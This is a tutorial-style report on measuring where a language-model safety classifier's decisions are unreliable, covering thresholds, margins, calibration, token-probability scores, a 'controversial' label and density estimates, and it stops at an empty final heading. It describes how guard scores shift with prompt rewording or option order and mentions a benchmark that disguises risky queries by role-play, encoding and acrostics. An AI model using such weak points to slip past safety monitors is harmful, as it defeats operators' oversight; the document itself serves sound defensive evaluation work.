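# Measuring the Uncertain Region of a Safety Classifier

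## What a safety classifier does and what counts as its uncertain region

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm under a written policy. Companies that offer a language model to the public often run a classifier alongside it to check users' requests and the model's outputs. The classifier gives each output a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for outputs that are more likely harmful. Software passes outputs that score below a threshold to the user and flags or blocks the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, an output that scores 0.51 gets the same treatment as one that scores 0.99. Some of these decisions are much less reliable than others, and the outputs on which they are unreliable form the classifier's uncertain region. The region's location and size depend on the rule used to define it.

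### From score to decision

Many current safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models with extra training for this one task. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, distinguish prompt classification, which uses only the user's request, from response classification, which uses the request and the reply together. In both, the guard model first classifies the text as safe or unsafe, and if the text is unsafe, it then picks a category of harm from a fixed list. The score and the threshold are used in the first step.

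Systems differ in what they do after a classifier flags something. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) analyses a setup in which a refusal replaces the blocked output. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models, and most blocked requests may still get an answer from the company's next most capable model.

The usual threshold is 0.5, mostly out of habit. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for South-East Asian languages and cultures, reports that two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, scored highest on F1 at a threshold of around 0.1. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags. The threshold made little difference for Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model without the guard models' safety training. Anyone who draws an uncertain region around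 0.5 should therefore first check that 0.5 is a sensible threshold.

### Misses, false alarms and a running example

The classifier makes an error when it fails to flag a harmful output (a miss) or flags a benign one (a false alarm). The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that it does not flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign outputs that it flags. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are harmful.

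The invented example below uses the same numbers throughout. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, so prevalence is 1%. The range in each row includes its lower limit.

| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Benign | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 95,000 | 50 | 94,950 | pass |
| 0.1–0.3 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,450 | pass |
| 0.3–0.5 | 800 | 80 | 720 | pass |
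| 0.5–0.7 | 500 | 120 | 380 | flag |
| 0.7–0.9 | 400 | 200 | 200 | flag |
| 0.9–1 | 800 | 500 | 300 | flag |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | |

The misses are the 180 harmful outputs in the first three rows (50 + 50 + 80), or 18% of the 1,000 harmful outputs. The false alarms are the 880 benign outputs in the last three rows (380 + 200 + 300), or 0.9% of the 99,000 benign outputs. There are almost five times as many false alarms as misses, despite the lower error rate, because benign outputs are so much more common. Slightly more than half of the 1,700 flagged outputs are benign. If prevalence were 10% and both error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 9%.

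Real traffic has no "Harmful" column until people read the outputs and label them. This is slow, and they will disagree on some labels.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.3 the example classifier would miss only 100 harmful outputs but raise 1,600 false alarms, while at 0.7 it would miss 300 and raise 500. Operators sometimes accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew many legitimate users would encounter false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* similarly reports that a new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A high false-alarm rate can therefore be deliberate and doesn't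 necessarily mean that the classifier is poor.

### The margin

An output's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.45 and 0.55 both have a margin of 0.05. A small error in the score can reverse the decision on either output, so Ball and Haupt expect both kinds of error to grow near the threshold.

They also prove a result about the value of the whole system. Suppose that as the score rises, blocking never becomes less worthwhile and passing never becomes more worthwhile, and that the threshold is the score at which the two are equally good. Then the value of the better option is lowest at the threshold and never falls as the score moves away in either direction. In their experiments, they trained four language models with a reward for outputs with a large margin and a reward for helpfulness, and this lowered the harmfulness that reached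 the user for all four. This supports the idea that it is bad for an output to score near the threshold.

The result depends on a well-placed threshold, though, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the example, blocking the outputs that score 0.5–0.7 prevents 120 misses but adds 380 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Blocking the row below as well would prevent 80 more misses and add 720 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than nine times as bad. A threshold of 0.5 therefore suits an operator who considers a miss between about three and nine times as bad as a false alarm. For an operator who considers misses much worse than that, the close decisions are at lower scores, and a small margin around 0.5 marks the wrong outputs as uncertain.

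### Four rules for drawing the region

The simplest rule is a band, a stated interval of scores around the threshold, such as 0.3 to 0.7. It needs no labels and no second model. Some systems use a version of it to make decisions. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for language models that work in Bangla, refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. It sends a remaining prompt to review if no label has a probability above 0.55, and it allows the rest. With only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", these settings would leave the uncertain region empty, because a prompt with at most 0.55 on "safe" has at least 0.45 on "unsafe", and the guard would already have refused it.

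The uncertain region can also be defined as a range of calibrated probabilities, which looks like a band of scores but uses a different scale. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of outputs scored 0.7 are harmful. If the scores are poorly calibrated, labelled data can be used to convert each one into an estimated probability of harm. The region is then the set of outputs with an estimated probability between, say, 30% and 70%.

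Conformal prediction uses a classifier's scores to assign each output a set of labels, with a guaranteed error rate as long as new cases resemble the labelled cases used to set the cut-offs. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) shows how to keep these sets as small as possible. A label enters the set if its probability reaches the cut-off for that label, so an output can be labelled "harmful", "benign", both or neither. "Both" means that the method cannot rule out either label without exceeding the permitted error rate. "Neither" can occur when the permitted error rate is generous, when the two classes are easy to separate, or when an output resembles neither class. The uncertain region consists of the outputs that receive both labels or neither, and its size depends on how much error the operator tolerates. In a simulation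 in the paper, an ambiguous zone appeared when the permitted error for each class fell from 20% to 10%, and it grew at 5%.

The last rule defines the region as the set of outputs on which several judges disagree, and it does not need the classifier's score. The judges are language models asked to decide whether an output is safe. This set can be large. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), three judges labelled about 2.46 million outputs and were unanimous on 75.1% of them. Those labels described how a model had responded, for example by complying, refusing or redirecting the user. Finer labels give judges more ways to differ, so the remaining quarter is not an estimate of how often judges disagree on whether an output is safe.

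These rules select different outputs, sometimes with no overlap. In the running example, a band from 0.3 to 0.7 covers the third and fourth rows of the table, where only 10% and 24% of outputs are harmful. If each output gets the harm frequency of its row, a calibrated range from 30% to 70% instead selects the two rows at the top of the scale, where harm is close to an even chance, at 50% and 62.5%. Neither region contains all the errors, and the band contains fewer than half of them.

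Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found a similar gap in 142,658 real online comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Yadav tested whether the closeness of a cheap commercial classifier's score to 0.5 could identify the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen comment from that quarter ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen one from the rest. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the classifier's scores gave 0.46. The classifier was often confident about sarcasm, giving scores of 0.96 to comments that 30% to 60% of raters had called toxic.

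This may not hold for all classifiers. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the same classifier reached 0.56, and systems built specifically to detect toxicity did better, up to 0.77. A band may therefore catch a fair part of the contested content with a good specialist classifier but almost none with a general one, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

### Why an output is ambiguous

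Four different things can make an output hard to classify, and they call for different remedies.

One source of uncertainty is missing context. "Mix the two together and leave it for an hour" is good advice about flour and water but bad advice about some pairs of cleaning products, and a classifier that receives only this sentence cannot tell which is meant. The three judges in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* saw outputs without the requests behind them. They agreed less on refusals and safe redirections than on compliance, and the paper gives the hidden request as the likely reason. Human moderators also have trouble judging intent. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million moderation actions on the discussion site Reddit and found that moderators disagreed on about one case in seven, often over trolling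 and other conduct where the text does not show what the writer meant. Most of the 24 communities dealt with politics or other controversial subjects, so the share for ordinary conversation could well be lower.

A policy may also fail to settle the case. Suppose it forbids "offensive language" and an output explains to a pupil what an insult in Shakespeare means. The context is complete, but the policy has no rule for quotation in teaching. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, measured how much of this kind of doubt fuller rules remove. They gave a language model 37,286 moderation decisions from one Reddit community and had it check whether the community's rules would also support the opposite decision. When the model saw only the rules' headings, it judged that they would for 18.2% of decisions. The figure fell to 8.8% with short descriptions and 7.4% with the full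 text, which included exceptions and worked examples. More than half of the apparent ambiguity therefore came from leaving out the detail of the rules. This community had refined its rules for over a decade, and a newer policy might have less detail to add.

People's values differ too. A wedding speech with a mild joke about vicars can strike one reader as disrespectful and another as charming, even if both know the occasion and have read the same policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When the first labelled content "rude", the second often labelled it "safe". Two of the paper's authors reviewed one of these disagreements, and one accepted both decisions while the other preferred the first model's. Content that divides human raters in this way is contested content, and more data will not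 produce a correct label for it.

The remaining cause is a gap in what the model has learned. "To kill a child process, send it a termination signal" is routine programming advice. It is unambiguous to a reader who knows computing and raises no dispute about policy or values, but a classifier trained on little technical text could give it a score of 0.6 because of the words "kill" and "child". Rewording the text can test for this kind of error. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges gave inconsistent verdicts on translations and paraphrases of the same response. Since the meaning had not changed, the inconsistency came from the judges.

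Labelling mistakes can look like any of these. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of annotators who should label only a model's reply but label the whole exchange instead. The resulting disagreement is about the task rather than the output, and the remedy is better instruction and checking. For a gap in the policy, the paper recommends clearer wording, and for differences in values, deliberation about whose views should count. Missing context and ignorance are more technical problems, which call for giving the classifier the rest of the conversation and better training, respectively.

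Any of these causes can produce a score of 0.5. A panel's vote count is not much more informative, because splits over values, context or plain noise can produce the same count, as *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) points out. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the cause directly by letting the moderating model answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Inconclusive evidence sends the case to a senior reviewer, and an inconclusive definition leads to a revision of the guidelines.

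The hardest distinction to draw is between an unclear policy and a conflict of values because, as Oesterling and colleagues note, whoever clarifies a vague rule usually has to choose between the values at stake. O'Herlihy and Català add that some vagueness is deliberate, since broad principles let moderators deal with situations that policy writers did not foresee. An operator with a deliberately vague policy will always have some outputs in the uncertain region, however good the classifier becomes.

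## Getting a usable score from the classifier

Bands, calibrated ranges and conformal sets all start from a score between 0 and 1, but a guard model outputs only the word "safe" or "unsafe", which does not show how close the decision was. An operator who has access to the probabilities the model assigned to each word can use them to measure this.

### Reading the score from the label tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. Liu and colleagues take the logits of the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens at the position where the model gives its verdict and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The score is the exponential of the "unsafe" logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of both logits. The calculation is the same for guard models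 that answer "yes" or "no" instead.

Suppose "unsafe" has a logit of 18.0 and "safe" has 17.2. Then:

score = e^18.0 / (e^18.0 + e^17.2) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69

In the running example, this output falls in the 0.5–0.7 row, and the software flags it. Over the whole vocabulary, the model might put 60% on "unsafe", 27% on "safe" and 13% on everything else. Dividing 60 by 87, the total for the two labels, gives the same 0.69. The remainder is also worth recording, because when it is large, the model was probably about to write something other than a verdict, and the renormalised score hides this.

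Getting a score need not take more computation than getting a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) end the prompt with the beginning of a structured answer, stopping where the label belongs, and read the logits for the next token without generating any text. This is harder when a model splits a label into several tokens. Bachar and colleagues have the model answer with a single digit that stands for the label, so they can read the probabilities the same way from different models.

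### The log-odds scale

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For a score computed from two label tokens, the log-odds equal the difference between the tokens' logits, which is 0.8 in the case above.

| Score | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 | 9.21 |

Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 fall in the same bar of most histograms, although the first means odds of 99 to 1 and the second 9,999 to 1. On the log-odds scale, they are further apart than 0.5 and 0.9. The same is true of scores near 0, where the log-odds are negative.

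Guard models give many extreme scores. Liu and colleagues plotted the confidence of four guard models, and for three of them, most predictions fell between 90% and 100%. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms may need a threshold in that range, where scores rounded to two decimals leave very few to choose from. It is therefore better to store the logit difference than a rounded score. The log-odds scale does not make the scores more accurate, though, and a model that gives odds of 9,999 to 1 can still be wrong one time in ten.

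### When token probabilities are hidden

Some providers return only the text of the answer. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) could read token probabilities from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not from gpt-5.4-mini. The usual substitutes are to ask the model how confident it is, ask the same question several times and count the answers, or average the stated confidence over several runs.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared these signals on four datasets using Qwen3-32B. The tasks were judging sentiment and classifying products and questions, not safety. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

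| Signal | Cost | Share of answers on the five most common values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 1.0× | 0% | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 1.7× | 92% | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence, two likeliest labels | 2.3× | 93% | 0.69 |
| Agreement over four samples | 4.0× | 100% | 0.57 |
| Mean stated confidence over four samples | 6.8× | 45% | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence weighted by digit probabilities | 1.7× | 1% | 0.67 |

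Stated confidence ranks answers reasonably well in this comparison, but it is very coarse. On a set of film-review sentences, the model used only eight confidence values, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. To reach 98% accuracy, an operator would have had to set aside 39.7% of answers, because no threshold would set aside a share between those two.

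Coarse confidence values can also leave the uncertain region empty. A confidence of 60% in "unsafe" gives a score of 0.6, and 60% in "safe" gives 0.4. If a safety classifier never reported confidence below 60%, it would have no scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so a band from 0.45 to 0.55 would be empty even if many of its decisions were doubtful. *ConformalGuard* (2026) examines how such coarse scores affect classifiers that must keep false alarms rare.

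*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found the same pattern in six models, which were asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions of knowledge and mathematics. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more efficiently, but the gain was small for the best of them.

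Stated confidence also tends to be too high and to depend on the wording of the prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), it was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the token probability for the same answers, and it exceeded accuracy by even more. When the prompt was paraphrased, one model gave almost none of its confidences in a readable form on three of five datasets. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that stated confidence changed with the wording of the request, though less for larger models.

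Token probabilities have a clearer advantage over stated confidence on safety tasks than in the table. Chegini and colleagues set the threshold for the model QwQ-32B so that at most 1% of benign texts raised a false alarm. Token probabilities then caught 30.6% of harmful texts on average, while stated confidence caught 10.0%, and none on five of the nine datasets. The two signals ranked the texts similarly, so stated confidence probably did worse because its values were too coarse to allow a useful threshold that strict. Hu also found that token probabilities ranked errors best.

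Agreement over repeated samples fails for a different reason. If a model answers without reasoning and samples in proportion to its probabilities, the share of "unsafe" answers is just an estimate of the hidden token score, and a poor one unless there are many samples. Four samples allow only five shares (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), and it takes about 100 samples to estimate a score near 0.5 to within 0.1. Four samples also do little to distinguish extreme scores from each other, since all four answers are "unsafe" about 66% of the time for an output with a score of 0.9 and about 96% of the time for one with a score of 0.99.

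Averaging stated confidence over four runs gives more distinct values and a better ranking than agreement, but it costs almost seven times as much as getting the label alone. Merdjanovska and colleagues get nearly the same quality from a single run by weighting each possible digit of the stated confidence by its probability. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, it contributes 87. If the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, it contributes 4, for a confidence of 91%. The method raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630, and on the film reviews an operator would have needed to set aside only 28.1% of answers to reach 98% accuracy. It requires token probabilities, which some providers hide. With those providers, averaged stated confidence is probably the best choice for anyone who can afford it.

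Using the whole distribution instead of the most likely answer also works for models that grade text on a scale. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average grade, weighted by token probability, was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Having a model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict usually makes the verdict more accurate but can make the score less useful. Chegini and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and tested it on nine sets of prompts and responses. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 40.0% of harmful texts when it answered directly but only 13.8% when it reasoned first.

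This happens because reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, whether the verdict is right or wrong. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and read the score at that point. For one harmless input, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.99. Averages over many false alarms rose similarly, although some of that rise is inevitable because the researchers selected inputs that ended with a high score. The loss of recall does not depend on that selection. An uncertain region measured as a band around 0.5 can therefore shrink while the errors remain.

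Bachar and colleagues also found that reasoning inflated confidence in content moderation, and they left reasoning out of their reported results. Hu's results include an apparent exception, in which a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had better-calibrated scores than the ordinary version. But the two versions differ in their training as well as in whether they reason first.

Instructions can recover some of the detection lost when a model reasons before answering. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, the share of harmful texts it caught after reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset, with 1% false alarms. Direct answers still did better overall. On a different task, checking whether answers matched their source documents, averaging the scores from a direct answer and a reasoned one combined the strengths of both.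 The researchers did not test averaging on safety.

### Classifiers with a third label

Some classifiers have a label for doubtful cases. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts text into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines text as "controversial" if its harmfulness may depend on context or if applications could reasonably have different policies on it.

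The team had few examples of "controversial" content, so it created the label from disagreements between models. It split its training data into two halves and trained two models on each half, one strict and one loose, by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. (The team writes in one paragraph that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, and in the next that they make it stricter.) Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and any example the two models disagreed on was labelled "controversial". The team later used a larger model to help correct labelling mistakes. The "controversial" category is therefore closer to a band around the decision boundary than to a record of what people disagree about. For their "inconclusive" labels, Bachar and colleagues instead ask the model why it is uncertain.

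An operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The better choice depends on the policy used to label the data. For the version with 4 billion parameters, strict mode scored an F1 of 90.9 on the Aegis prompts and loose mode scored 75.3. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, strict mode scored 67.9 and loose mode 80.2. A version trained without the "controversial" label scored 86.1 on Aegis and 70.2 on OpenAI's dataset. The team's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each dataset. This overstates the performance an operator can expect, because an operator has to choose a mode before seeing the correct labels.

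Token probabilities can turn the two modes into two scores. The loose score is the probability of "unsafe", and the strict score adds the probability of "controversial". Suppose the classifier gives 35% to "safe", 40% to "controversial" and 25% to "unsafe". The loose score is then 0.25 and the strict score is 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, only the strict score leads to a flag, so the decision depends on how the operator treats "controversial".

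A Chinese benchmark from September 2026 can be used to measure how often that happens. For *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 538 risky questions and statements based on 269 points in a safety policy. They disguised these in 21 ways, such as role-play, encoding or hiding a phrase in the first letters of lines, which gave another 8,877 queries. Four language models each answered all the queries, giving 37,660 responses. Three other models labelled each response "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed", and a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Three experts checked a sample that ranged from 20% of the unanimous cases to 80% of those where all three labels differed.

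The researchers used these labels to compare seven safety classifiers on the responses to disguised queries, leaving out 465 responses whose reference label was "disputed". They scored only Qwen3Guard twice, counting its own doubtful outputs first as safe and then as unsafe.

| Doubtful outputs counted as | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54.60% | 6.81% |
| Unsafe | 39.83% | 14.93% |

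Nothing changes between the two rows except the treatment of the middle category. The fall in the miss rate, 14.77 points, is therefore the share of harmful responses that Qwen3Guard put in that category, and the rise in the false-alarm rate, 8.12 points, is the share of benign ones. Weighting each by the size of its class gives the width of the region:

(7,040 × 14.77% + 28,003 × 8.12%) / 35,043 ≈ 9.5%

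Of about 3,300 responses, roughly 1,040 were harmful. Counting all of the responses as unsafe adds 2.2 false alarms for every miss it prevents.

The width measures how often Qwen3Guard used the middle category, not how often it was wrong. It also labelled about 2,800 harmful responses "safe" and about 1,900 benign ones "unsafe", and these roughly 4,700 errors outnumber all the responses in the middle category. On ordinary traffic, the width would probably be much smaller than 9.5%, because every query in the benchmark was risky and most were disguised.

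### Checks before measuring anything

A few hundred outputs are enough to reveal most problems with a score. The simplest check is to count the distinct values and the share of outputs on the most common one. If there are only a dozen values, listing the outputs at each value is more informative than drawing a band. Unreadable answers need a separate count. Yang and colleagues could not convert 625 of one classifier's answers into a label and left them out of its error rates, but deployed software still has to handle such outputs.

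Scoring the same outputs twice shows whether the score is repeatable. Hu ran five models with three random seeds each, and the error rates barely changed, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Those models had fixed weights and always gave their most likely answer, so a hosted model may vary more. Error rates can also stay stable while individual decisions flip in opposite directions, so the two sets of scores should be compared output by output.

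Rewording the instructions is a harsher test. Hu paraphrased them for four general-purpose models on three datasets, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model still leaned towards the same kind of error. But the size of the error could change a lot. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97% to 49%.

The order of the answer options can matter even more. The models in Hu's test chose between (A) for "flag" and (B) for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of immoral actions to missing 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Two of the four models reversed their main kind of error on at least one dataset. If a preference for one letter adds a constant to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes it. For example, log-odds of 1.4 and 0.2 average to 0.8, which is a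 score of 0.69. The difference between the two log-odds, here 1.2, measures how much the order matters.

These checks also set a minimum width for any band. In the running example, 1,300 outputs score between 0.3 and 0.7. If a harmless change to the prompt can move a score by 0.2, the decision on any of these outputs could flip, and a narrower band would exclude some of them.

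## Counting how many outputs fall near the threshold

An operator can estimate how much traffic falls near the threshold from a random sample of outputs and their scores, without labelling anything. The count shows how many decisions a small change to the score or the threshold would reverse, but not how many decisions are wrong.

### Sampling outputs and computing margins

The sample should come from real traffic and give every output the same chance of selection. It must include outputs that the software blocked, because a sample of what users saw would contain nothing above the threshold. Benchmark prompts are a poor substitute because they contain a much larger share of risky requests than real traffic.

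The operator scores each sampled output and computes its margin. In the running example, 1,300 of the 100,000 outputs (1.3%) fall in the band from 0.3 to 0.7. Only the low quantiles of the margin add useful detail. The median margin is above 0.4 because 95% of outputs score below 0.1, and it would stay above 0.4 even if the number of outputs in the band doubled. The first percentile is about 0.15, assuming scores are spread evenly within each row, so the 1,000 outputs closest to the threshold lie within about 0.15 of it.

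The two sides of the threshold are worth reporting separately. In the example, only 0.8% of the outputs that pass have a margin below 0.2, but 29% of the flagged outputs do (500 of 1,700). A small change to the classifier could therefore remove a large share of the flags while barely changing the share of traffic that passes.

The operator should fix the width of the band before looking at the scores, so that nobody can choose a width that makes the classifier look better. The band should extend on each side of the threshold at least as far as a harmless rewording of the classifier's instructions can move a score.

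For thresholds far from 0.5, it is better to set the band's width on the log-odds scale. Two of the guards in *SEA-SafeguardBench* did best at a threshold around 0.1, where a band of 0.2 on each side would extend below zero. The band from 0.3 to 0.7 covers odds from 3:7 to 7:3, a factor of 7/3 on each side of even odds. Applying the same factor to the odds at a threshold of 0.1 gives a band from about 0.045 to 0.21.

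### The density at the threshold

The density at the threshold is the share of outputs per unit of score at that point. It gives the effect of a small change in the threshold directly. Let F(τ) be the share of outputs that score below a threshold τ, so that the classifier flags a share of 1 − F(τ). If the operator raises the threshold by a small amount δ, the outputs that score between τ and τ + δ now pass. Their share is:

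F(τ + δ) − F(τ) ≈ δ × f(τ)

Here f(τ), the density, is the slope of F at the threshold. The approximation treats the density as constant over the distance δ.

In the example, the band holds 1.3% of outputs over a width of 0.4, which gives a density of 0.013 / 0.4 = 0.0325. Moving the threshold by 0.01 should change about 0.0325% of decisions, or 33 in 100,000. For a move of 0.2, the formula predicts 650 changes per 100,000. The table shows 500 if the threshold rises to 0.7 and 800 if it falls to 0.3, because higher scores are rarer within the band. The formula is therefore reliable only for small moves.

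The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the density from a change in decisions. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a guard that checks an answer after each sentence and stops it once the score reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 reduced the share of harmful answers that the guard interrupted from 95.0% to 94.3%. Dividing this drop of 0.007 by the threshold change of 0.06 gives a density of about 0.12. The density would have been 1 if the scores that decided these cases had been spread evenly from 0 to 1, so this guard's performance on harmful answers depends little on the exact threshold. This estimate covers only harmful answers, but the guard also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers at the lower threshold.

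### Histograms and kernel estimates

A histogram is the simplest way to see the density. One bar should end at the threshold, so that no bar mixes passed and flagged outputs. If the bars differ in width, their height should be the count divided by the width. The table does this for the example on both scales.

| Score | Outputs | Outputs per 0.01 of score | Outputs per 0.1 of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
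| 0.1–0.3 | 2,500 | 125 | 185 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 800 | 40 | 94 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 500 | 25 | 59 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 400 | 20 | 30 |

The table leaves out scores below 0.1 and scores of 0.9 or above because those two ranges extend to infinity on the log-odds scale. An operator with the individual scores could divide those ranges further and see where most of the traffic lies.

A kernel estimate replaces the bars with a smooth curve. It puts a small bump on each score and adds the bumps together. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives the formula for the density at a point x:

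f̂(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

The xᵢ are the n sampled scores, K is the shape of the bump (often a normal curve) and h is the bandwidth, which sets the bump's width. The bandwidth affects the curve much more than the shape does. A bandwidth that is too small leaves accidental wiggles in the curve, and one that is too large smooths away real features. Doubling the bandwidth roughly quadruples the error from oversmoothing and reduces the random error by about 30%. The best bandwidth shrinks slowly as the sample grows, halving only when there are 32 times as many scores.

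Software usually chooses the bandwidth that minimises the error over the whole curve. With guard scores, that bandwidth depends mostly on the huge group of clearly safe outputs, so it may not suit the sparse region around the threshold. A simple check is to repeat the estimate with half and then twice the bandwidth.

Kernel density estimates work badly on the 0–1 scale because the smoothing spreads scores near the ends to impossible values below 0 or above 1. *Probit transformation for kernel density estimation on the unit interval* (Geenens, 2013) avoids this by stretching the scale so that 0 and 1 move to infinity, estimating the density there and converting it back. Its transformation is based on the normal distribution, but log-odds also move 0 and 1 to infinity. To convert a density from log-odds to scores, the operator divides it by p(1 − p), where p is the score. This multiplies the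 density by 4 at a score of 0.5, by 11 at 0.9 and by 101 at 0.99.

Any error in the estimate grows by the same factor. In a test with 1,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Geenens's simple version worked well in the middle but produced sharp false peaks and dips near the ends. Geenens corrects this with a more elaborate estimator. An operator with a threshold of 0.99 can instead report the density on the log-odds scale.

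### Confidence intervals for a rare band

Few outputs fall in the band, so a small sample gives a poor estimate of the share that do. The textbook 95% interval for a share p̂ from n outputs is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on a normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 data points in which such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The interval also has zero width when no outputs in the sample fall in the band, which wrongly suggests certainty.

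The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For k outputs in the band, it is:

(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that this is similar to adding about four imaginary observations, half inside the band and half outside. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for yes/no data. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

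| Outputs sampled | In the band | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 0.6% to 2.0% | 0.8% to 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 130 | 1.1% to 1.5% | 1.1% to 1.5% |

If 1.3% of all outputs fall in the band, about 7% of samples of 200 would contain none of them. Estimating that share to within a tenth of its value takes about 29,000 scores, which is feasible for many operators because nobody has to read the outputs.

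Outputs from the same user tend to resemble each other, so ten of them carry less information than ten from different users. Anglin found that intervals for such data are accurate only after correcting for this similarity. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per user and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same user. With ten outputs per user and a correlation of 0.1, a sample of 10,000 is equivalent to about 5,300 independent outputs. Drawing single outputs at random from millions, instead of whole conversations, mostly avoids the problem.

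The density estimate should also have a 95% interval. For a normal kernel, Chen's formula is f̂ ± 1.96√(0.28 f̂ / (nh)), where f̂ is the estimated density, n is the number of scores and h is the bandwidth. In the example, the density at the threshold is about 0.0077 per unit of log-odds. With 10,000 scores and a bandwidth of 0.3, the interval runs from 0.0060 to 0.0093. Moving the threshold by 0.01 would change between 24 and 37 decisions in 100,000. The formula ignores the error from oversmoothing, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

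### Errors outside the band

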